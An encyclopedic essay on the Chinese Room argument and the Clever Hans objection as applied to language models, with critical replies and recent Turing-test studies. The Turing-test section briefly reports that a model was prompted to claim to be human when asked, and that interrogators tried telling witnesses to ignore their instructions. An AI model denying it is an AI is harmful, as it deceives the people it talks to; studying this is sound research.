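# The Chinese Room and Clever Hans objections to machine understanding

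## The two objections and what each denies

The Chinese Room argument and the Clever Hans objection are two reasons to doubt that a machine understands something, even when its answers are good. The first comes from philosophy and the second from animal psychology, and people now raise both against language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether such models understand what they read and write.

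The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out when certain other shapes come in, and he becomes so good at following them that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word. A computer running the same program would not understand either, Searle concluded, since the computer has nothing that he lacks. (Any language he did not know would have served. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the choice of Chinese tendentious, because it presents a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible.)

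Clever Hans was a real horse who drew crowds in Berlin in 1904 by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when the questioner did not. Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, a movement the questioners did not know they were making.

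### How a machine learning system gets its abilities

Searle was thinking of programs that people wrote by hand. One such program, from Roger Schank's group at Yale, answered questions about short stories set in restaurants by using a stored description of what normally happens in a restaurant. Machine learning systems are instead trained on data.

Most of them are neural networks, which are large sets of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength, called "weights". The network takes in numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels. Each unit combines the numbers that reach it, with some connections counting more than others, and the last layer produces estimates of how likely it is that the photograph shows a dog, a lemon or a key. Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary and the estimates are worthless. Engineers then supply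 many correctly labelled photographs, and an algorithm compares the estimates with the labels and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough rounds, the network can label photographs that were not among the examples.

Nobody specifies which features the network should respond to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that as training corrects an image network's errors, its first layers might learn to respond to edges and basic shapes, and its deeper layers to faces and objects. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, relevant or not. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can score well on cows by responding to grass.

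A language model is a neural network that predicts text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. The network converts each number into a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and then adjusts each vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features related to both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The network then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In training, the right answer is the token that does come next in the document, so the engineers need no human labels and can use enormous quantities of text from the internet.

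Developers then train the model further, using examples of instructions with suitable responses and people's ratings of its answers. They also train the newer "reasoning" models on problems, where the model produces a string of intermediate tokens before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this later training and to extra computation when the model is used.

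Keller and Eisenmann remark that one can think of the vectors as encoding possible meanings of the tokens. Much of the argument over the Chinese Room is about whether "meaning" can be taken literally here.

### Four terms

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* counts among the forerunners of Searle's room. The person following the instructions need not know how to play chess, or even that a game is going on. To him "N–QB7" is a string of marks that the rules tell him to write down, so he is working only with syntax. His opponent also understands its semantics: a knight moves to a particular square.

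Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought about Manhattan is about Manhattan. The term has no special connection with intending to do things. Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of mental states, which they have by themselves, from the derived intentionality of a sentence on paper, which is about something only because somebody interprets it that way. In his view, computers have only derived intentionality, so the symbols in a computer can be about restaurants only for the people who write the program and read the output.

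Functionalism is the view that what a mental state does in a system makes it the state it is, whatever the system is made of. The usual comparison is a door stop, which can be a brick, a rubber wedge or a heavy dictionary, as long as it holds the door. If functionalists are right, an alien with no neurons could be in pain, and a computer could perhaps understand a story. Searle's immediate target was what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer understands by virtue of running a suitable program. "Strong" here doesn't refer to how capable the computer is. If Searle's argument works, it also counts against functionalism, especially the version that treats the mind as an information-processing system.

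### Right for the wrong reasons, or right without meaning

*Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* (Pepperell, 2022) considers the two objections together. In 2021 DeBERTa, a language-processing network, beat the human scores on some of the tests in SuperGLUE, a collection of reading and reasoning tasks. One type of question gives a statement, such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and asks whether the cause was the sun rising or the grass being cut. Pepperell allows that a machine that reliably answers such questions correctly has understanding of a sort, but he raises two doubts. The machine may be "right for the wrong reasons" because it relies on accidental correlations in its data, which is the Clever Hans objection. It may also lack "semantic appreciation", its own grasp of what the words mean, which is the worry that Searle's room illustrates.

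The shadow question shows how much the two objections differ. "Sun" and "shadow" presumably occur together in a lot of text, "cut" and "shadow" in much less. A system could therefore choose the right answer from the association alone, without understanding what causes what. One can test for this by writing questions in which the associated word belongs to the wrong answer and seeing whether the score drops. Even if it doesn't, someone persuaded by Searle can accept that result, and any number of others like it, and still deny that the system knows what a shadow is.

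The Clever Hans objection is an empirical guess about why a particular system did well on a particular test. A better test that removes a cue can answer the objection, at least for that cue. Carl Stumpf, the Berlin psychologist who led the investigation of Hans, took this attitude, writing in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he had been ready to change his views about animal minds if careful examination left no other explanation of the facts.

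The Chinese Room is an argument of principle. Searle grants at the outset that the room's answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, so better test scores cannot refute him. A critic has to find a fault in his reasoning.

In 1980 Searle could easily concede that a program might converse like a person, because no program came close to doing so. As late as 2001 Robert Damper, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, dismissed the argument, saying that such a program was so distant that it amounted to science fiction. Leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine but still fail at some basic tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The exam results make Searle's supposition seem much less fanciful than it did to Damper, while the failures on basic tasks help sustain the Clever Hans suspicion.

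Pepperell blurs the difference at one point by summarizing both criticisms as the charge that machines, by their essential nature, do not authentically understand at all. He then suggests that a lack of consciousness may partly explain both shortcomings. The charge fits Searle's objection well enough but fits the Clever Hans objection poorly, because the investigators did not object to the horse's nature, and a horse that could really count would have passed their tests.

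The two objections still resemble each other. Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like a human being, we would find it rational and even irresistible to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learn that a man inside is matching meaningless symbols by rule, we drop the idea because we have another explanation of the behaviour. Pfungst's discovery of the head movements had the same effect on the belief in a counting horse. In 2002, two AI researchers, Simon and Eisenstadt, called the Chinese Room itself a Clever Hans trick, claiming that close observation would expose the man. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they do not explain how one would expose him or how this would affect the argument. The comparison also fails on the important point, because Hans's performance collapsed when the questioner did not know the answer, whereas the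 man in the room goes on giving equally good Chinese answers after he is exposed.

### Four combinations

Since the objections are independent, a system may be open to one, to the other, to both or to neither.

The Clever Hans objection applies to the horse himself, since he could not do arithmetic. The Chinese Room argument does not, because Hans was an animal with a brain and Searle accepted that animals have minds. Searle thought it natural to ascribe intentionality to apes, monkeys and dogs, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. He does not mention horses, but he had no obvious reason to exclude them. Hans presumably understood a fair amount about stables and people.

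Unlike the horse, an adding machine does add the numbers it is given, including in sums that nobody has tried before. It needs no hints from the person at the keys, so its answers would have stayed correct even if Pfungst had kept every questioner ignorant of them. Yet Searle says the adding machine understands "exactly nothing". He treats this as a clear case from which the discussion can start, rather than as something the Chinese room proves. The man with the Chinese symbols is in the same position as the adding machine, but his case is more striking because he produces fluent conversation.

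A language model that passes a test by relying on a familiar pattern is open to both objections. Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test whether children can keep track of what other people think. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the character believes is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe how, in 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave such stories to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then changed details, for example by making the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn. In many of his examples the model got the original story right and the altered one wrong, which suggests that it was responding to the usual shape of the story. This evidence is not conclusive, because later researchers traced many errors of this kind to the model's weak knowledge of the physical world (a transparent bag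 lets people see in) and found that spelling such things out removed many of them. However its mistakes are explained, GPT-3.5 is a program running on a computer, so the Chinese Room argument applies to it. A later model might handle the transparent bag and every other variation anyone devised. It would then escape the Clever Hans objection, but by Searle's lights it, like the adding machine, would still not understand, however much its answers improved.

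The room also contains a system open to neither objection, which is Searle himself answering in English. In his story, the people outside pass him questions in English as well as Chinese, and his answers in both languages look equally good to them. He can answer the English questions because he knows what a hamburger is and what a customer's storming out without paying implies about it. He understands the words, and his answers don't depend on a stray cue. But humans can be open to the Clever Hans objection too. An example is a student who passes a multiple-choice exam by choosing the longest option, having noticed that it is usually correct. This method works only until the examiner changes habits.

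## The Chinese Room argument, premise by premise

Searle wrote his 1980 paper about the story programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale. People routinely answer questions about things a story leaves out, and to do the same, the programs needed a stored description of a restaurant visit, which the group called a "script". In one of Searle's two examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the other, the customer is very pleased with his hamburger and tips the waitress well. Searle leaves out of both stories whether the man ate the hamburger. Anybody who knows restaurants will answer "no" for the angry man and "yes" for the pleased one, and Schank's programs could print the same answers.

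Whether the programs understood the stories depends on what "understood" means. In a 1978 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank counted his program SAM as understanding a story if it could build a "linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing what happened. For the angry customer, the chain would presumably run from the burned hamburger through his anger to his leaving. A programmer can check the links in such a chain, so by this definition it is fairly easy to tell whether SAM understands. But people ordinarily mean more than this by the word, and SAM might get every link right without knowing what a hamburger or anger is. Schank later gave up his looser use of the word, and held in 2015 that no computer can understand what you tell it.

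Searle attributes the claims he attacks to "partisans of strong AI", and exempts Schank in a footnote. These partisans hold that the machine literally understands stories and that its program explains how people understand them. Searle does not object to weak AI, his name for using computers as a tool to frame and test hypotheses about the mind. He also accepts loose talk, such as saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He objects to the literal claim, and cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people.

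### The man with the rule book

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes, so he imagines himself in the place of Schank's computer. Locked in a room, he receives three batches of Chinese writing. The second comes with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. The third comes with more rules, for matching its symbols to the other two batches and for handing certain symbols back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, which is all "formal" means in "formal symbols". Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules the program.

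Suppose the story is the one about the burned hamburger. Searle compares squiggles, applies the matching rule and passes out more squiggles, which a Chinese reader takes to mean that the man in the story did not eat the hamburger. Searle doesn't know that the squiggles mention a hamburger, or even that they tell a story. Answering the same question in English serves as a control. Searle, the story and the quality of the answers are the same both times, yet he understands only in English, so good answers can't be enough for understanding. In the Chinese case he also has the entire program, and that isn't enough either. Searle thinks changing the program wouldn't help, because a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding anything.

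Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed. He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But the computer's understanding, he writes, is not partial like his German: "it is zero." This matters because engineers might have improved a partial understanding by giving Schank's program a bigger script, but if it understood nothing, a longer rule book only gives the man in the room more shapes to look up.

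Searle is more cautious about whether the program explains human understanding. Someone might suggest that he is only matching more symbols when he reads English. Searle admits he has not shown this to be false, but he finds it incredible and thinks nobody has offered a reason to believe it.

### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the case against strong AI to two premises and a conclusion:

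1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The "I" in the argument can be Searle or anyone else who knows no Chinese. The argument is a refutation by counterexample. Strong AI makes a claim about every system that runs the program, whatever it is made of, so one exception is enough to refute it. A person working through the rules with pencil and paper also runs the program. Functionalists usually regard their indifference to materials as a strength, but it is also why strong AI's claim applies to Searle in the room.

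The opening premise does little more than state strong AI, so critics tend to attack the claim that Searle could run the program without understanding. Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, argued in 1991 that the man isn't running the program at all. In a real computer a symbol directly causes the next step, whereas in the room a person has to read the symbol and act on it. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of the "zillions" of criticisms he had met, and he seems to have the stronger case. During the Second World War, Turing wrote instructions in English for human "computers" who worked on German codes and did not need to know what their calculations were for. It would be strange to deny that they carried out his instructions.

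Another critic, Hauser, objected in 2002 that Searle infers too much from how things seem to him. It seems obvious to the man in the room that he understands no Chinese, but perhaps he understands it unconsciously. People who understand a language normally know that they do, and Hauser suggests that this case might be abnormal. That is possible, but the man would be a very odd speaker of Chinese, since he couldn't tell anyone in English what any of his answers meant.

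The step from the premises to the conclusion is more problematic. Strong AI attributes understanding to "the system", but Searle's premise is about himself. Schank was not clear about what was supposed to understand. The title of his 1978 article attributes understanding to the computer, while the text attributes it to the program. If the program understands, or the man and the rule book together do, then the man's own ignorance may be irrelevant. This is the systems reply, the most common reply from Searle's critics.

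### The wider argument and its limits

In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle gave a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four lines:

1. Programs are purely formal, that is, syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, that is, semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough to constitute semantics or to guarantee it.
4. Therefore programs alone are not enough to constitute minds or to guarantee them.

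The thought experiment supports only the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. The man has all the syntax of the Chinese conversation but doesn't understand what it means. Searle takes the premise that programs are purely syntactic from the definition of a program. Most people will grant the premise that minds have contents, since they have thoughts about things such as hamburgers.

Searle also appeals to the practice of logicians. To build an artificial language, a logician lists some symbols and the rules for combining and transforming them, and only then, if at all, assigns the symbols an interpretation. The rules do not determine which interpretation that will be. If the systems reply is right, and the man and his rule book together understand Chinese, then the room is no longer an example of syntax without semantics, and the comparison with logic is the only remaining support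 for the premise. That comparison supports the premise only if a running computer is enough like a logician's language.

Searle holds that machines can think, although people sometimes take his argument as a proof that none can. Asked whether a machine could think, he answers, "We are precisely such machines." He thinks a manufactured machine could think too, if it had neurons sufficiently like ours. He allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and he treats this as a question for scientists, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. He even grants that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that our brains think and can be described as running some program. He denies only that a thing could understand *solely* because it runs the right program.

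A computer that understood for some reason beyond running a program, such as the physical properties of its parts, would not refute Searle. He holds that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that anything else that understands must have equal powers. He doesn't identify which properties of neurons produce understanding, but he insists on the difference between simulating a process and duplicating it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and a simulation of lactation doesn't produce milk. These comparisons assume that understanding resembles rain and milk. It might instead resemble chess, since a computer that simulates a chess player makes real moves and can beat an opponent.

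### Is a running program only syntax?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who disputed Searle's argument for decades, attacked the premise that programs are purely syntactic. He noted that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even a simple addition. A program running on a machine can, because the machine is a physical object in which one state causes the next. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, made the point with a 1996 parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax can't make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The argument fails because it treats a recipe carried out in a kitchen as if it were still words on a page.

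The parody is weaker than it seems. A cake gets its crumbliness from flour and butter, and a cook who follows the same steps with wet sand will not get a cake. Searle had already made this kind of argument about programs in 1980. He accepted that any particular machine running a program has physical effects, but set them aside because the same program can run on something that lacks them. His examples include an English speaker, a set of water pipes, and a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If understanding depends on the ingredients, as crumbliness does, Searle is right that running a program is not enough to produce it.

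Chalmers and Dennett need understanding to depend on something that all these machines share. One candidate is the fixed way each machine must move from one state to another depending on its input. This pattern is a real feature of the machine, whether valves or transistors produce it. Dennett took Searle to be denying that reorganising such a pattern could ever give an object a mind, whereas Dennett thought this "is precisely what could give something a mind". He added that, in practice, probably only organic brains could run the right sort of program. The recipe and room examples can't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about what happens in each.

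Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued in 1988 that programs already have "a toehold in semantics" because they cause things to happen. Characters in a program can act as switches, so one instruction turns a pixel red and another makes a car's transmission change gear, which links each instruction to its effect. Boden claimed only a toehold, and these links fall far short of knowing what a hamburger is. Defenders of the robot reply, which gives the computer a body with cameras and limbs, hope to get much closer to understanding by building on the same kind of causal link.

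Searle's story also tends to hide a difference between the man and the machine. The man looks at a shape, recognises it and consults a rule, but nothing inside a computer reads or recognises anything. Voltages change, and people find it useful to describe the changes as operations on ones and zeros. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a computer to a toaster, which could be described as a device for rewriting light squares as dark ones. That description raises no puzzle about how syntax could produce toast. If computers are like this, the question is whether the right physical causes can give a state meaning, and the logician's symbols are a poor guide to the answer because they cause nothing.

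Georges Rey, a defender of functionalism, adds that symbols can have meaning even when a program picks them out by their form. A clerk who files letters alphabetically pays no attention to their contents, but the letters still have contents. Searle could answer that the letters have only derived intentionality, because people wrote them and will read them. That is a fair answer about letters, but to extend it to computers he needs a reason why a computer's states could not have meaning of their own, and the fact that programs are formal is not such a reason.

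### The wall and the word processor

In the 1990s Searle also claimed that syntax isn't a physical feature of computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying, "I should have seen it ten years ago, but I did not." He argued that computation exists only relative to an observer who interprets a physical process as computing something, and that an observer can interpret anything that way. For example, the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, an early word-processing program, so the wall is running WordStar if an observer interprets it that way. A person's thoughts don't depend on an observer in this way. It would follow that no scientific theory could explain thinking as computation, and that the computational theory of mind is worse than false, because it has no clear sense.

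Block, Chalmers and the philosopher John Haugeland reply that the wall is not running a program. Running a program involves counterfactuals, facts about what the machine would have done with other inputs. When a typist presses "j" on a computer running WordStar, a "j" appears, and if she had pressed "k", a "k" would have appeared. An observer might match the movements of the wall's molecules, after the event, with the computer's states during one typing session, but the match would not show what the molecules would have done if the typist had pressed a different key. Haugeland adds that a real symbol has to be something the system can reliably write and read back, and a wall can do neither.

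This reply seems right. Rey also points out a gap in Searle's inference. Physics contains no definition of a logical "1", but it doesn't follow that ones exist only for observers. Physics contains no definition of a predator either, and a fox is one whether or not anyone observes it. Searle's new claim could also undermine the Chinese Room argument itself. If running a program is a matter of interpretation, somebody could interpret Searle as running the Chinese program before he saw the rules, and following them would make no difference. The reply from counterfactuals makes "this machine runs that program" a factual statement, and so gives strong AI a definite claim that Searle's earlier arguments may or may not refute. It does not show that running a program produces understanding.

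### Has any program passed the Turing test?

Searle's story assumes a program good enough to fool native speakers, which Damper still thought fanciful in 2001. The argument requires only that such a program be possible, but readers may trust their reactions to the story more when the imagined machine resembles one that exists.

Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) starts from that question. Turing also predicted that, with machines around the year 2000, judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often cite this prediction as the test's standard, but *Who are you?*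 (2026) points out that it was not part of the criterion.

In an experiment first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each interrogator chat on a split screen with a person and a machine at once. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as the human witness. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which of the two was human. Some models received only brief instructions to pass as human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a "persona", which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check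 that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine as the human this often:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
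| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would take the model for the human 50% of the time. They could not reliably tell Llama with the persona from a person, and they took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human significantly more often than they took the actual human. The persona's effect makes these figures hard to read as a measure of understanding. GPT-4.5 went from 36% to 73% when it was told to write like a particular sort of young person, and it is hard to believe that its understanding doubled.

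The interrogators did not probe very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Conversations had a median of eight messages. Interrogators who typed nonsense or tried known tricks, such as ordering the witness to ignore its instructions, were right most often. To see whether more time would help, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 fifteen-minute games, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. They count three systems that reached at least 50%. Only two did so in the shorter games, so GPT-5 must be the third.

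A smaller study removed the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2, because the model was presumably trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the study may have missed a modest advantage for the judges, and the model was also given the approximate length of the human's answer. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human 23 times and were right only twice.

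Machines have done less well in other tests. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken conversations correctly told humans from machines 73% of the time. In a 2025 test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. The typed tests nevertheless largely refute Damper's complaint that a program able to pass belongs in science fiction. But they fall short of the program Searle imagined, whose answers nobody could distinguish from a native speaker's, however shrewd the questions.

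ChatGPT's denials that it understood meaning once looked like an obstacle to passing a Turing test. In 2024 it told a questioner that it understood English words but, when then asked about Searle, said it did not truly understand meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a system which argues that it understands nothing will not pass the test, but that developers might fix this. In the Finnish study, it was enough to include a line in the prompt telling the model to say it was human if anyone asked.

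## Whether the whole system understands if the man does not

Searle argues that because the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either, however well the program converses. People who give the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but reject the conclusion. He couldn't answer a single question without his ledger of rules, scratch paper and files of Chinese symbols. They argue that he is only one part of a system, and that the system understands the stories. In 1986, Georges Rey compared him to a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out instructions. Someone who thinks a computer understands Chinese presumably doesn't mean that this chip would understand it without the memory and the program.

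Searle found the reply so implausible that he was embarrassed to answer it. He asked how the man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese if the man did not. In a letter in The New York Review of Books, he insisted that the paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain, and his correspondent answered that nobody had claimed it did.

### From the part to the whole, and back

The philosopher Jack Copeland objected in 2002 that if part of a system doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the whole system doesn't. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had already pointed out that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, but the whole brain does. In 1984, the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and thought only in Chinese. The neurons would find it hard to believe that by squirting chemicals at one another they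 made up somebody who understood English, even though they did.

Copeland can make his objection without claiming that the room understands anything, because he denies only that Searle has proved it does not.

Searle's answer avoids inferring from the part to the whole. He imagines that the man memorises the ledger and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors instead of in the room. Everything in the system is now inside the man, and he still has no idea what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand either, because it is just a part of him.

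This removes the bits of paper, but Searle now has to infer in the other direction, that if a man doesn't understand something, no part of him can. Copeland doubts this too. He says that parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most people who can catch one couldn't solve a tensor equation if asked. The example isn't perfect, since it is doubtful that those parts of the brain *understand* the equations. But Searle is offering a proof, and he gives no general reason why a man must understand whatever a part of him understands.

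### One head, two speakers

Searle had already considered the suggestion that the man who memorises the rules contains two largely separate subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they aren't remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But this describes what the man knows about the symbols. Searle can apply it to the Chinese subsystem only by assuming that the subsystem knows no more than the man does, which his critics deny.

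Cole and the philosopher Ned Block both compare the memoriser to someone with multiple personalities. In *The mind as the software of the brain*, Block (1995) argues that a person can carry out the steps of a system that understands Chinese without understanding Chinese himself, and perhaps without knowing that he is carrying them out. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* reprints the passage, in which Block concludes that such a body "houses two genuinely distinct intelligent systems". If you asked the memoriser about hamburgers in Chinese, you would get as good an answer as he would give in English, but he couldn't tell you what the Chinese answer meant.

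Searle asks what reason there is to think the system understands Chinese if the man does not. He finds only one, that the man produces the right Chinese answers by running a program, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. He therefore accuses his opponents of begging the question by "insisting without argument" that the system must understand.

Some defenders of the systems reply do beg the question. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese", which assumes that behaviour is enough to establish understanding. The charge doesn't apply to Copeland, because he needs only the possibility that the system understands, and a proof that leaves this possibility open has failed. Another philosopher, Shaffer, tried to strengthen the reply in 2009. He agreed that its familiar versions beg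 the question, but argued that a version about possibility succeeds, because understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation in some possible worlds. Searle would probably not accept that there are such worlds. It seems better to say, as Copeland does, that Searle hasn't ruled them out.

Searle also objects that the systems reply implies that minds are everywhere. He says that his stomach, at some level of description, processes information and runs many programs. If having inputs, outputs and a program in between is enough for understanding, then his stomach understands, and so do his heart and liver. Defenders of strong AI can answer that they attribute understanding only to systems that run the right program, and that a stomach can't give sensible answers to new questions in Chinese. Searle responds that an interpreter could treat the stomach's input and output as information too.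 He later uses the same reasoning to claim that a wall runs WordStar, and the reply from counterfactuals works against both arguments.

### The virtual mind reply

Running the program might create a new agent, a "virtual mind", that understands Chinese and is distinct from both the man and the whole system of man, ledger and paper. Marvin Minsky suggested this when Searle's paper first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Video game characters are the usual analogy. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and it would be odd to call the console itself clever or stupid because of them.

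Cole developed this reply in the 1990s, starting with the conversation in Chinese, which Searle mostly does not describe. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people's restaurant visits. A program that could pass any Turing test would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers depend on the rule book and the database, not on Searle's height or breakfast. Cole therefore argues that if somebody in the room understands these questions, it is somebody whose history and opinions differ from Searle's.

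His second argument is meant to show that this somebody isn't the system either. Suppose the same program also answers questions in Korean. The Chinese answers are those of, say, a retired teacher in Chengdu who remembers her first classroom. The Korean answers are those of a young sailor from Busan who hated school. Each denies knowing a word of the other's language. Cole's reasoning then goes roughly like this:

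1. If there are minds behind these answers, one understands Chinese and no Korean, and the other understands Korean and no Chinese.
2. Nothing can both understand Korean and fail to understand it, so the teacher and the sailor are two different minds.
3. There is only one system, and it can't be identical with two different minds. Nor is there any reason to identify it with the teacher rather than the sailor.
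4. So neither mind is identical with the system, and for the same reason neither is identical with the man.

Cole argues that if anybody understands the Chinese questions, it is somebody other than Searle, whose ignorance would then be irrelevant, but he hasn't shown that anybody does understand them. Even the conditional claim is open to doubt. A bilingual novelist who knows Korean can write dialogue for a character who doesn't. Similarly, the system might understand both languages while producing the words of two people who each know only one. The sailor's denial that he knows Chinese would then be fiction, and the system would be the only thing there that understood anything. We can't determine from the answers alone which description is right.

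The virtual mind reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at once in the same place, and had not adequately answered the point. John Haugeland similarly objected that Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out the processes of another mind, step by step, when there is no reason to expect that doing so would give him access to that mind's thoughts.

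In 2002 the physicist Roger Penrose objected to the idea of a virtual mind by enlarging the room to the size of India, with the inhabitants carrying out the program. He thought it very implausible that their work could produce a disembodied understanding that made no difference to their own consciousness. The idea is strange, but his objection rests on how implausible he finds it, and someone who already thinks that minds depend on organisation will find it less implausible. Penrose also has separate reasons, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, for thinking that computation can't account for consciousness, but the room doesn't support them.

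Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has defended Searle since the 1980s, scornfully dismisses virtual minds as a resort to metaphysics. He thinks the issue is whether the program itself can understand, and he connects understanding with feeling, including the feeling that a sentence makes sense. By that standard, a virtual teacher in Chengdu would need feelings of her own, and no amount of fluent Chinese shows that she has any. This is a good reason not to believe in her yet, but Searle had promised to prove that she couldn't exist, and it doesn't prove that.

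Anyone who wants to do more than find gaps in Searle's argument also faces the difficulty of identifying what would be thinking. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that thought requires a being that thinks. If programming a computer could produce thought, that being might be the computer, some part of it, the program or something else. Olson found that hardly anyone had discussed which it would be, and that a satisfying answer was hard to find.

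### What in a language model could understand?

Chatbots have since made Olson's question much more concrete. The chips in a data centre carry out each step, as the man in the room does, and hardly anybody supposes that they understand the conversation. Other candidates include the model's weights, the particular conversation, and the character who seems to be speaking.

A file of weights does nothing by itself, like Dennett's program on the shelf, but a company can run many copies of it at once. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, asks what consciousness could be in something so unlike an animal, and cites Thomas Aquinas's inquiry into angels as a precedent. One view he describes, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, is that the self is the underlying model, although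 each running copy is also a candidate for selfhood.

The same post discusses a stranger possibility from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that a lasting conscious subject is behind all the characters a model plays. He calls it a "shoggoth", after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Like the bilingual novelist, the shoggoth would understand everything while its characters claimed to know less. Birch adds that ten shoggoths might help produce one user's "friend" while also producing millions of characters for other people.

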